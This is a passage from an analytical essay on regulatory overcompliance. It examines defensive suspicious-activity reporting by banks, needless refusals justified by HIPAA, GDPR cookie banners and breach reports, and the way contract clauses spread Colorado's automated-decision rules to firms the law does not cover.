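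The early US record fits the model. Takáts found that FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But this evidence covers one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Takáts calls his policy proposals suggestions for debate because the evidence is scattered.

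Institutions of all kinds filed a little under 700,000 reports in 2004. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.3 million for fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million for 2023, 4.7 million for 2024 and 4.8 million for 2025. Some of the increase came from new kinds of business having to file, and some may reflect more fraud, so the totals cannot show how many reports were defensive.

Investigators do use the reports. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened had a main subject named in at least one bank secrecy filing, a category that includes the $10,000 cash reports. But only 11.7% of their cases began with such a filing. About 20,000 reports, or 0.4% of the year's total, named subjects of five FBI programmes, though many other agencies also search the database.

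These figures point to a weakness in Takáts's model, which assumes that the only information in a report is that the bank filed it. Real reports contain names and details that investigators can search. A report filed out of caution can still help a detective who already suspects the person it names, even if it would never have raised suspicion by itself. So excess filing probably does more damage to the search for new suspects than to existing cases.

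### How banks misread their duties

Regulators have recently identified several duties that banks had imagined or exaggerated. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), institutions came to treat this as a requirement to review a customer again after every report. The agency said that no such requirement exists, that a transaction near $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a report, and that banks need not document a decision not to file. A bank that believes it must write a memo to justify not filing may well find it easier to file.

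FinCEN announced these answers to stop institutions "needlessly expending resources". JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the reforms would ease burdens "without undermining law enforcement efforts". Because the answers clarify the law without changing it, they offer a rare test of whether banks were filing reports out of uncertainty. They appeared on 9 October 2025, just after the 2025 fiscal year ended, so the fiscal 2026 total will be the first that could show a drop in filings.

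Some of the harm from misreading a rule has fallen on customers. The law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and banks' explanations to customers when they restrict or close an account are "typically minimalist", according to Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026). The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC explained in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that secrecy covers the existence of the report but not the underlying facts, so a bank may tell a customer that it rejected a deposit or closed an account because of suspected fraud.

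In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform that would rewrite the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes so that they concentrate on higher-risk activity. Institutions had complained in an earlier consultation that they could not set priorities when the rules were ambiguous or examiners' expectations were unclear. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reads the proposal as a signal that regulators should pursue serious or systemic failures rather than minor technical ones. The proposal was still pending in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

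### Passing duties along by contract

Contracts can impose a law's duties on firms that the law does not cover. Suppose a software company sells an interview summariser to 500 customers, 50 of whom use it in ways that Colorado's act covers. Asking each customer how it uses the tool might cost $200, or $100,000 in all. Putting the same compliance clause in every contract costs almost nothing, so the other 450 customers may have to keep records or accept restrictions that the legislature never meant for them.

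These clauses tend to accumulate. The Law Department Management Blog's *Deeper knowledge of the law and its possible effect on risk aversion* observes that lawyers add a protective paragraph for each new risk they meet and never remove one, for fear of being blamed later. Most procurement contracts are private, so outsiders can rarely measure how often this happens with AI.

Colorado's regulators have proposed making one such transfer compulsory. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, defines a "midstream developer" as a firm that builds someone else's covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to another developer or a deployer. If the recipient will configure the product further before using it, the midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts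 to obtain all the documentation the original developer had to produce, and pass it on.

In the draft's worked example, a company builds an application on other firms' large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. The rule covers documentation for any "Covered ADMT" in the product, but the example refers to "any ADMT". A general-purpose language model may not be covered on its own, in which case its maker may have no such documents to give. A cautious application company could still demand them from every supplier, and a supplier could write them to avoid losing the sale.

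A regulator's leniency does not bind the parties to a contract. Crenshaw (2026) responds to Colorado's revised draft of 6 October on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He complains that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. A supplier that has signed a strict clause has a further problem, since its customer can sue over a minor breach that the attorney general would ignore.

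Documentation can also help firms apply a rule to fewer tools. The August draft requires developers to describe the kinds of consequential decision for which a tool is and is not intended, and the categories of data it uses. A retailer unsure about its rota software could learn from that document whether the tool scores workers' punctuality, instead of paying an engineer to find out. If it can sort its tools without that expense, it has less reason to treat them all alike.

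### Advice that narrows a rule

Advisers also correct misreadings. Days after the 2025 answers on suspicious activity, Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) told clients that they need not file solely because a transaction is near $10,000. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) told banks that regulators wanted them to be more forthcoming with customers. Both firms told clients that the law required less than many believed, but only after regulators had said so. The misunderstanding about 90-day reviews had lasted up to 25 years.

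Some clients hire lawyers to find out how little a rule requires. Bundy and Elhauge note in *Knowledge About Legal Sanctions* that critics have condemned lawyers for giving clients truthful information that helps them escape punishment for wrongdoing. Lawyers' estimates of the same case can differ widely, so a firm that wants to leave its ranking system out of its compliance paperwork can keep asking lawyers until one agrees.

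## HIPAA and the refusals it does not require

American hospitals, schools and employers often cite the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) when they refuse to share information, sometimes when the law would let them share it. HIPAA's privacy rules took effect in April 2003 for most of the organisations they cover. The law's scope is fairly clear, however, so it is an awkward example for the claim that vague scope definitions cause overcompliance.

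The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule, which contains most of these requirements. HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*, which covers 2024, lists whom the rule binds: health insurers, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats), and health providers that send information electronically for transactions such as billing an insurer. Contractors that handle patient information for them must also follow parts of the rule. The rule does not cover restaurants or airlines. It also excludes employment records, even those a hospital keeps on its own nurses, and student records covered by the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA).

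An organisation covered by the HIPAA Privacy Rule may disclose patient information only where the rule permits or requires it. The rule permits disclosure for treatment and payment, to public health agencies, to relatives involved in a patient's care, and to researchers under certain conditions. It requires disclosure in very few cases, mainly when patients ask for their own records. So a hospital that refuses a disclosure the rule only permits usually does not violate the rule.

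### Vaccination, relatives and treatment

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people often claimed that HIPAA made it illegal to ask whether somebody was vaccinated. HHS rejected this in guidance that the American Hospital Association (2021) reported on 30 September. The rule applies only to certain organisations, and it regulates how they use and disclose patient information, not what they ask. Even a hospital may require its staff to prove they are vaccinated. The myth has some basis, since a doctor's office generally needs a patient's written authorisation before telling her employer or an airline about her vaccinations. But nobody who had read the rule would think it stopped a restaurant from asking a customer, so vagueness can't explain the mistake.

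Doctors may also speak to a patient's relatives, despite a common belief that HIPAA forbids it. HHS has said since 2003 that they may share information directly relevant to a relative's or friend's involvement in the patient's care. If the patient is present and able to decide, the doctor may speak if the patient agrees, does not object when given the chance, or seems from the circumstances not to object. If the patient is unconscious or absent, the doctor may speak if, in the doctor's professional judgment, it is in the patient's best interests. For example, a surgeon may tell a woman in the emergency room that her husband has had a heart attack, and a doctor may explain the right dose of a medicine to a roommate who has come to collect the patient.

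This part of the rule is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because its content depends on a judgment about each case. A nurse who takes a call from a man claiming to be the patient's son has to make that judgment quickly, and refusing is the safer choice for her.

Some hospital staff also think they need a signed consent form before sending records to another hospital for treatment. According to an older HHS guide, providers can share them "without getting a signed patient authorization or jumping through other hoops". *Permitted Uses and Disclosures* (2016), from ONC, the federal office that promotes electronic health records, gives the example of a hospital that sends a patient's records to a rehabilitation facility. The hospital is not responsible for what happens to the records once the facility has properly received them.

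Staff who refuse to send records to another provider for treatment may be mistakenly applying a HIPAA limit that covers many other disclosures but not this one. The limit allows organisations to disclose only the minimum information necessary, and a health lawyer quoted in *Physicians get new clarification* (2016) calls working out that minimum "the tricky part".

### Complaints to the regulator

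The Office for Civil Rights, part of HHS, enforces the rule. It resolved 28,228 complaints in 2024 and closed 17,466 of them, or 62%, before starting an investigation. Its reasons included that the law did not cover the organisation, the conduct was lawful, or the complaint came too late. It resolved another 33% by advising the organisation. According to HHS, 255,953 of the 370,578 cases the office closed between April 2003 and October 2024, or 69%, were not eligible for enforcement.

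These figures suggest that many people misunderstand the law, but they are weak evidence of overcompliance. The totals include late and withdrawn complaints, so they overstate the misunderstanding. They also reflect what patients believe, and a patient can wrongly believe that a clinic broke the law when the clinic refused nothing. The data would miss most needless refusals, because a daughter who is refused news of her father has no violation to report.

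### Identical requests to different hospitals

Better evidence comes from medical research, where scientists often send the same request to many hospitals. A hospital can give researchers identifiable records without each patient's authorisation if an ethics committee, usually called an institutional review board, waives the requirement. The committee must find, among other things, that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the study would be impracticable without the waiver. One committee's waiver can cover every hospital in a study, but each hospital may insist on its own review.

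*Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, a chapter of a 2009 Institute of Medicine report, describes a study in which University of Washington researchers asked 19 hospitals for records to check the accuracy of birth data. The researchers encouraged the hospitals to rely on the university's own approval, but none did. Nine insisted on a review by their full committee, and the main reason they gave was fear of HIPAA's civil and criminal penalties.

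In the other study, researchers sent 27 hospitals in Los Angeles County the same protocol for observing how well a decision rule identified children seriously injured in car crashes. The study would not change anyone's treatment. Six hospitals refused, and the others took a median of 118 days to approve it. Before the Privacy Rule, all 27 had approved a riskier trial of ways to manage children's airways in emergencies. The researchers blamed the Privacy Rule for most of the difference but could not prove it, and the hospitals may have become more cautious about research for other reasons.

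A study of preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, shows how much recruitment can depend on a hospital's interpretation of HIPAA. Roberta Ness, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, tracked how many women her team recruited each week as the hospital changed its policy.

| Period | Hospital's policy | Women recruited per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | Before the Privacy Rule | 12.4 |
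| April–September 2003 | No waivers | 2.5 |
| October 2003 – mid-2004 | Waivers, if the woman's own care provider agreed to the contact | 5.7 |
| June 2004 | No waivers, after a merger | 3.3 |

In 2002, before the rule took effect, the hospital had also stopped recruitment for four months while it decided what to do. Recruitment more than doubled when the hospital began granting waivers and fell by about 40% when it stopped granting them, although federal law had not changed. These figures come from one study at one hospital. Even the more generous policy brought in fewer than half as many women as before, and some of that gap may come from the rule itself.

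### Surveys of researchers

Ness also led a national survey for the Institute of Medicine in 2007. The 1,527 respondents were members of 13 epidemiological societies who had submitted a study to an ethics committee since the rule began. On a five-point scale of how much harder the rule had made research, 68% chose one of the top two scores. Only 26% thought it had done a great deal to protect participants' privacy. According to AP's *Privacy rule takes its toll on research*, one in nine respondents had abandoned a research idea because they expected a refusal under the rule.

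The survey's most useful questions described five invented studies that a committee should approve without patients' authorisation, some of them with a waiver. Depending on the study, between 5% and 34% of respondents thought their own committee would refuse. These figures are researchers' predictions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Nobody can calculate the response rate, because many epidemiologists belong to more than one society.

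Some of the trouble researchers reported comes from requirements of the rule itself. In a randomised trial at the Mayo Clinic with 6,939 people, 55% took part in a survey when no HIPAA authorisation form was needed, compared with less than 40% when it was. In another, 39% of African Americans invited to join a trial of a blood-pressure drug were willing without the form and 27% with it. Clearer guidance on scope would not prevent these losses in participation, but waiving or redesigning the form might.

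Hospitals also make the forms harder to read than they need to be. A study of templates from 125 academic medical centres and 31 independent boards found a median reading level of first-year college, while about half of American adults read at or below the level of a 13- or 14-year-old. The researchers thought institutions were using the forms more to protect themselves from liability than to inform anyone. If so, this overcompliance made it harder for patients to understand what they were signing.

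In the San Francisco Bay Area, 17 hospitals restricted the state cancer registry's access to patient data after HIPAA's privacy rule took effect, although state law required them to report cancer cases. The dispute took two years to settle and nearly ended a study of why African Americans there had a higher risk of lung cancer. The hospitals had misread the law, and their mistake could have harmed the patients they meant to protect.

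The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that over-interpretation of the rule was common. It also treated opinion surveys as anecdotal evidence, and the surveys it reviewed date from 2003 to 2008, when the rule was still fairly new. Not all were negative. In one survey of research centres attached to health plans, 59% of investigators and 90% of ethics committee administrators said the rule had strengthened patients' privacy.

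### Virginia Tech

After a student shot and killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in April 2007, President Bush sent three cabinet members to discuss the wider issues with educators, mental health workers and police in a dozen states. The Department of Justice's *Report to the President on Issues Raised by the Virginia Tech Tragedy* (2007) describes confusion about privacy law in every breakout session. Some participants had wrongly believed that federal law forbade them to share information or made them liable for doing so. Almost everyone thought these fears limited information sharing more than the law did.

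Virginia's review panel, not the cabinet members, investigated the shooting. *Failure to Communicate Played Role in Va. Tech Tragedy* reports that the panel found that campus administrators, counsellors and police had all thought federal privacy laws barred them from discussing the gunman with one another. People who have just failed to prevent a disaster also have a reason to blame the law. The federal meetings only collected opinions, so they show that the confusion was widespread but not how often it stopped someone from sharing a warning.

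Part of the confusion was about scope. A student's file at a campus clinic may fall under HIPAA or FERPA, and a counsellor has to know which law covers it before she can look up the exceptions. State laws, some of them stricter, complicate the question.

### Why staff refuse

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, although they may have claims under state law. Fines are rare. The Office for Civil Rights settled or imposed penalties in 152 cases between 2003 and October 2024, about seven a year, totalling $144.9 million. Only nine of the complaints it resolved in 2024 ended in a payment, and at least two of those payments were for withholding records. An organisation that multiplied the size of the penalty by its likelihood, as in the earlier model, would have little reason to stop a nurse from talking to a patient's son.

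Fear of penalties may still matter if people overestimate them, just as readers of personnel journals could have overestimated the threat of wrongful-discharge suits. In a 2007 survey of 396 health services researchers, 16% said that fear of penalties had stopped organisations from giving them data, while 19% said that penalties had made no difference. Ethics committee members also worry about being sued personally, and such suits had become more common.

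Misunderstanding explains the vaccination myth well, because a customer risks no HIPAA penalty whether or not they answer a restaurant's question. It is a less convincing explanation for hospitals, which have lawyers, privacy officers and more than twenty years of published guidance, though a night-shift clerk may still misunderstand the law even if the hospital's lawyers understand it.

Privacy can also be an excuse. In April 2020 a man asked a New Jersey care home for his mother's medical records, and the home refused to release them without proof that he could act for her. He sent a power of attorney the next day but did not receive the records until December. Asking for proof was reasonable, but privacy law cannot explain the months of delay that followed, though the pandemic might. No one knows how often staff cite HIPAA just to save themselves work, and the evidence that they do is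 mostly anecdotal.

The uneven blame that makes compliance officers cautious could also explain most of these cases. A clerk may lose her job for telling a stranger about a patient, but if she turns away the patient's son, her supervisor will probably never hear of it. Ethics committees similarly gain nothing by approving another university's study. The lawyer in *Physicians get new clarification* adds that records staff come to think of the files as the hospital's own and feel responsible for them. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but uneven blame would account for refusals both by people who know the law and by people who do not.

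Organisations also undercomply with HIPAA. The office closed 797 compliance reviews in 2024, nearly all of which began with a data breach, and required the organisation to fix something in 84% of them. Cascade Eye and Skin Centers, a Washington State provider, paid $2.5 million after a ransomware attack affected the records of 291,000 people. The office found signs that it had never properly analysed the risks to its systems. Refusing to answer a relative's question costs a hospital almost nothing, while a thorough security review is expensive. It is unclear from these figures whether the organisations that refuse too often also have weak security.

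### What officials have tried

HHS has mostly relied on explaining the rules. It answered the question about relatives in 2003, and in September 2008 it published a longer guide so that providers would not withhold information unnecessarily, according to Relias Media's *HIPAA Regulatory Alert*. More fact sheets followed in 2016. The repetition suggests that the earlier explanations did not settle these points, although hospitals are always training new staff. HHS reports about 10.6 million visits to its HIPAA pages in 2024, but that figure doesn't show whether hospitals refuse less often.

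The Office for Civil Rights has also begun to punish refusals. In January 2024 it fined the New Jersey care home $100,000, nearly four years after the son's request. It fined American Medical Response, an ambulance company, $115,200 for taking more than a year to give a patient her records. Hall Render's *OCR Reaches 55th HIPAA Right of Access Settlement* (2026) counts 55 such enforcement actions by late August 2026. These actions make it riskier to ignore a patient's request for her own records, but they don't help relatives or researchers, whom a hospital may still lawfully refuse. Access to records was still the second most common issue in the complaints the office resolved in 2024.

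Congress went further in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with the exchange of electronic health information unless another law requires them or an exception applies. A hospital that refuses to send records to another hospital may therefore have to justify the refusal, even though the Privacy Rule permits the disclosure but does not require it. Providers violate the ban only if they know the practice is unreasonable, so a clerk who honestly misreads HIPAA may not violate it. Any improvement in sharing since then would be hard to credit to the ban alone, because hospitals have also adopted better software for exchanging records.

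In November 2026 HHS issued its first broad revision of the Privacy Rule in years. The rule halves the time allowed for answering patients' requests for their records to 15 days and makes transfers to their health apps free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). The 2021 proposal behind it also included a change that would let staff speak to an incapacitated patient's family on a "good faith belief" instead of "professional judgment", according to the law firm Fenwick. That wording could make it easier for a nurse to defend an honest mistake, but it would not require her to speak to the family.

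## European privacy law and consent banners

Many websites need permission from European visitors to store cookies, which are small pieces of data that a site saves on a visitor's device and can read back later. People who think privacy law makes firms do pointless things often cite the pop-ups that ask for this permission, but counting them shows little about overcompliance unless one also knows what each site does.

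The consent requirement behind these banners comes from Article 5(3) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive, though people often blame the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since a 2009 amendment, Article 5(3) has required a site to get consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device, unless the storage only serves to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, has no rule about banners, but it sets the standard of consent. People must give consent freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what they are agreeing to, and by a clear action, so a pre-ticked box does not count.

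The phrase "strictly necessary" works like a scope definition, because a site whose cookies all qualify does not need to ask for consent. National regulators do not always agree on how to interpret it.

### Three websites

A choir's website might set a cookie when members log in, a museum's might count its visitors, and a recipe site might earn money from targeted advertising.

The choir needs no banner. *What are the exceptions?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists keeping a user logged in during a visit among the uses likely to be strictly necessary. The answer would be less obvious if the choir wanted to keep members logged in for months, since the example covers only a single visit.

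The museum's director may think the statistics are essential, but the ICO judges necessity from the visitor's point of view, and a visitor can look up the opening hours without being counted. The museum therefore generally needs consent under Article 5(3). France's regulator, the CNIL, does not require consent for some simple audience statistics, so the museum might need a banner in Dublin but not in Paris. EU institutions also ask for consent. Visitors to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release about simplifying these rules, first see a request for permission to collect anonymous, aggregated statistics.

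Under the ICO's guidance, the recipe site clearly needs consent because advertising has never been exempt. The site could avoid asking by removing its trackers, though it would probably earn less from its adverts.

Of the three, only the museum has reason to be unsure about the law. Industry groups complain of a wider problem. One statement in the Bundestag lobby register objects mainly to breadth, arguing that regulators apply Article 5(3) even to establishing an internet connection, which brings in virtually every connected device.

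### Banners before and after the GDPR

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most popular websites in each EU country, 6,579 sites in all, as the GDPR took effect. The share with a cookie banner rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% at the end of May, then grew by only about one percentage point between June and November. They found only 37 sites that asked for explicit consent before setting cookies. Most banners at that time told visitors about cookies the site had already set.

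Specialist vendors soon sold more elaborate pop-ups. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected 680 pop-ups made by the five most popular vendors from the 10,000 most visited sites in the UK. Only 11.8% required a clear action to consent, made rejecting everything as easy as accepting everything, and left optional boxes unticked. In a field experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, which gives sites that depend on advertising revenue a reason to leave the button out.

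Studies using other methods had similar findings. Santos, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, examined roughly 400 banners on popular English-language sites and judged that 89% broke the law, often because the wording was vague or made tracking sound like a benefit. The systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a study in which 297 of 300 news sites used designs that steer people towards accepting.

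A consent banner can also look lawful when the site ignores the visitor's choice. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues built a tool that clicks through cookie notices and compares the choices offered with the cookies the site then sets. They ran it on about 97,000 sites popular in the EU. Of the sites that let visitors reject cookies, 65.4% probably still collected data from those who did.

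More recent crawls show improvement from a very low start. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. They detected banners on 22% of the sites in 2018 and 36% in 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering a way to reject rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. The paper treats a missing reject option as a breach, and by this measure more than two-thirds of these banners were still in breach. A study it cites, covering 254,148 sites in 31 countries, found that 15% of consent pop-ups met that study's minimum requirements.

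Archives store banners imperfectly, and replaying archived pages detected only about half of the banners researchers found by hand. The true share of sites with banners is therefore higher than 36%, and the trend is more reliable than the 36% estimate.

Within a few years, consent banners were a common sign of compliance across the European web, but the choice they were supposed to offer was usually missing or did not work. AI laws could produce the same pattern, because they too combine cheap, visible duties with expensive, hidden ones. Under Colorado's 2026 act, anyone can see whether an employer has posted a notice about its résumé ranker, but only people inside the firm can see whether anybody seriously reconsiders rejected applicants who ask for human review. A regulator that judged the law by counting notices would probably conclude that it was working, even if nobody seriously reconsidered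 those applicants.

### Consent vendors and regulators

Consent management platforms, the firms that sell consent pop-ups, are a product of these rules. Dimova and colleagues found the platforms' code on 11.6% of sites in 2018 and 40.3% in 2024, with three vendors accounting for about 62% of the market. Sites moved from free, simple tools to larger and often more expensive services.

Buying a consent banner service did not ensure compliance. In 2024, 55% of banners from the vendor Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 49% from OneTrust and 13% from Cookies Consent, a free tool. Among banners that sites built themselves, 27% had one. Vendors let customers change the design, so a site can pay for a banner and then turn off the reject option. Reject buttons spread at similar rates on sites with and without a vendor, which Dimova and colleagues take to suggest that website owners drove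 the change.

Site owners seem to have responded more to threats than to explanations. The CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020 and ended the grace period in March 2021, but neither event produced a clear jump in reject buttons on French sites. In December 2021 the CNIL fined Google and Meta for offering an "accept" button without an equally prominent way to refuse. The number of French sites with a reject button then jumped by March 2022, and again by September, after Google had promised to redesign its banner.

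The privacy group noyb got a similar response in 2021, when it sent complaints about 500 sites that used OneTrust. Within about three months, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems.

Other evidence favours guidance. Across 23 countries, the share of banners with a reject option was more closely correlated with whether the regulator had published cookie guidelines (0.62) than with how many cookie cases it had pursued (0.42). But the public may also care more about privacy in countries whose regulators publish guidelines. The finding that regulators matter suits the CNIL, which employs one of the study's authors, but anyone can check the archived pages.

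Regulators have sometimes made the rules less clear. The CNIL expects refusing to be as easy as accepting, while Dimova and colleagues quote Italy's regulator as holding that a visitor's first action must always be to give consent, never to refuse it. A publisher with readers in France and Italy cannot easily satisfy both regulators with one design. This vagueness is about what consent requires, so it affects even the recipe site, whose position under the scope rule is clear.

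The UK's record shows that much of the problem was undercompliance. According to Lewis Silkin's *ICO sets the record straight on storage and access technologies* (2025), the regulator found that 30% of the top 100 UK sites set advertising cookies without valid consent. It then checked whether the top 1,000 sites stored advertising cookies before visitors could refuse or after they had refused, and whether refusing was as easy as accepting. MLex's *Almost all top 1,000 websites in UK are ad cookie compliant* (2025) reports the results.

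| Outcome | Sites out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Passed without help | 415 |
| Failed, then passed after the ICO contacted them | 564 |
| Still failing in December 2025 | 21 |

These results come from the regulator's own tests of its own campaign, and the ICO (2025) describes the sites as compliant only "at the time of testing". Even so, more than half of the country's biggest sites were breaking a clear rule, and nearly all of them could comply once asked.

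### Overcompliance or a choice to track

Nobody seems to have counted how many sites show consent banners they don't need. *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest measurement, based on visits to about 1,500 European and North American sites from 18 countries. Sites with a banner stored a median of four long-lasting cookies from other companies, and sites without one stored a median of one. This is consistent with banners appearing mostly on sites that track visitors, as one would expect from the law.

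The true gap may be larger. A crawler that does not click "accept" will miss the cookies that a compliant site holds back until the visitor agrees. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) used a crawler that does click "accept" on the 10,000 most popular sites, and the average number of tracking cookies rose from zero to seven after it accepted. Most people who see a banner are therefore probably on a site like the recipe site, which has decided that tracking is worth the trouble of asking. The banner results from that decision and would exist even if the law were perfectly clear.

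However, the average would look much the same if a fifth of the sites with banners, perhaps including some run by choirs and museums, stored nothing that needed consent. A crawler could identify such sites by accepting every banner and recording which sites then set only exempt cookies. Someone would still have to decide whether the museum's statistics cookies are exempt, and regulators disagree about that.

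It is reasonable to expect some needless banners, because a vendor's cheapest banner may cost the museum less than a legal opinion, and visitors bear most of the burden. If 200,000 people a year each spend three seconds dismissing the pop-up, they lose about 167 hours in total, but no single visitor loses enough to complain. The museum loses some of its statistics when people refuse.

A banner on a harmless site like the museum's may also weaken the protection that banners give on sites that share data with dozens of companies, because people who see banners everywhere have a reason to dismiss them without reading. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

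Sites also undercomply. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared tracking in several countries. Among the 525 popular sites common to all of them, those without a banner connected to more trackers on average (9.6) than those with one (7.6). The pattern was the reverse among sites popular in only one country. Some of the countries do not require consent before tracking, so a missing banner is not always unlawful, but it does not show that a site is harmless.

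Together, the crawls suggest that overcompliance explains a minority of banners, and that most of the rest come from firms that choose to track users and then ask for consent badly. A clearer definition of what is strictly necessary would therefore probably reduce the number of banners only modestly.

### Unnecessary breach reports

The GDPR's breach notification rule also produced overcompliance, and in this case it has been counted. A firm that loses control of personal data must tell its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A misdirected email with three names in it probably falls below that threshold and a stolen medical database is well above it, but a firm may have little time to judge the cases in between.

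In September 2018, just over three months after the GDPR took effect, the ICO's deputy commissioner, Dipple-Johnstone, told a business conference that the regulator was taking about 500 calls a week on its breach line (*CBI Cyber Security*, 2018). In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not need reporting. Dipple-Johnstone said that some firms were over-reporting to be transparent, to manage what they saw as a risk, or because they thought they had to report everything, a belief the ICO had spent the previous year trying to dispel.

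This is close to the evidence that the claim about vague scope needs, because a conversation with an officer was enough to stop these callers filing a report. The harm to firms was slight, though, since a phone call is little trouble and the regulator's answer is free. The burden fell on the ICO, whose officers were taking about 170 such calls a week when they could have been investigating serious breaches. But the figures cover only firms that called, so they would miss any firm that wrongly decided it had nothing to report.

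The officers could answer because the callers described an actual breach. A vendor's question about whether a product might be high-risk when a future customer uses it would take longer to answer, so a phone line for AI laws might not work as well.

The EU's data omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would require firms to report breaches to the regulator only when they are likely to cause a high risk. This would narrow the duty, but firms would still have to judge what counts as "high risk", so they would face the same kind of doubt in fewer cases. The Commission also wanted a single EU-level entry point for incident reports, but member states rejected it in favour of national ones, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

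### Blocking European readers

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, some American publishers stopped serving European readers, although serving them was still lawful. The *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and other newspapers showed European visitors a message that the site was unavailable in their country. That August, the journalist Jeff South reported in Nieman Lab that more than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking these visitors, and that about a third of the 100 largest US newspapers had chosen to do so.

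The GDPR's reach outside Europe is open to argument. It covers foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A site does not offer Europeans a service merely because they can open it, so a local paper in Arizona with no European subscribers would appear not to meet the first condition. But if the adverts on its site track readers from page to page, the paper may be monitoring the behaviour of anyone in Paris who follows a link to it.

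The blocking is harder to attribute to doubt about whether the law applied. Suppose European readers bring the Arizona paper $5,000 a year in advertising and lawful consent tools would cost it $40,000. The paper would then block those readers for ordinary commercial reasons, even if the law plainly applied. A paper with many European readers might earn more from them than the tools would cost, and fear of a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover could then lead it to block them.

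Newspapers could also avoid legal risk without blocking European readers. *USA Today* gave its European visitors a stripped-down version of its site without the trackers. Papers that blocked readers instead were protecting their usual way of advertising or avoiding the work of building a second site. The European readers whose privacy the law protects lost access to those papers. They could usually find American news elsewhere, but someone following a court case in a small town might not find other coverage.

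### Changing the cookie rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added three exceptions to the consent rule, for statistics, for adapting a site's appearance to the user's preferences, and for locating someone who needs emergency help. They took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026).

The museum can now count its website visitors without asking for consent, provided it meets the ICO's detailed conditions. It may record how many people come, which pages they read and for how long, and use the totals to improve the site. It may not track individuals or keep their records once it has compiled the totals. It can hire an outside analytics company only if that company uses the data solely on the museum's behalf, so the museum, like the retailer with the rota software, has to know what its supplier does with the data. It must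 also explain the statistics clearly and offer a simple, free way to object, so a cautious museum might replace its consent banner with a similar-looking notice.

The same act raised the maximum penalty for breaking the cookie rules to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to *ICO Cookie Crackdown 2.0* by the law firm ZwillGen. The clearer exception lets the museum stop asking for consent, but the larger fine makes a mistake about the exception's conditions more costly. No exception covers advertising, although the advertising watchdog Check My Ads reports that the ICO advised the government in May 2026 on seven possible exemptions for it, including contextual targeting and fraud prevention.

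The EU has not yet changed its law. The Commission's November 2025 data omnibus, which is separate from the omnibus on AI, would have moved the cookie rules into a new Article 88a of the GDPR, with a short list of purposes that need no consent. One was audience measurement that a site carries out solely for its own use. Article 88b would have let people set their preference once in their browser and required websites to respect it. Dimova and colleagues favoured this idea because the sites that profit from consent would no longer design the request for it.

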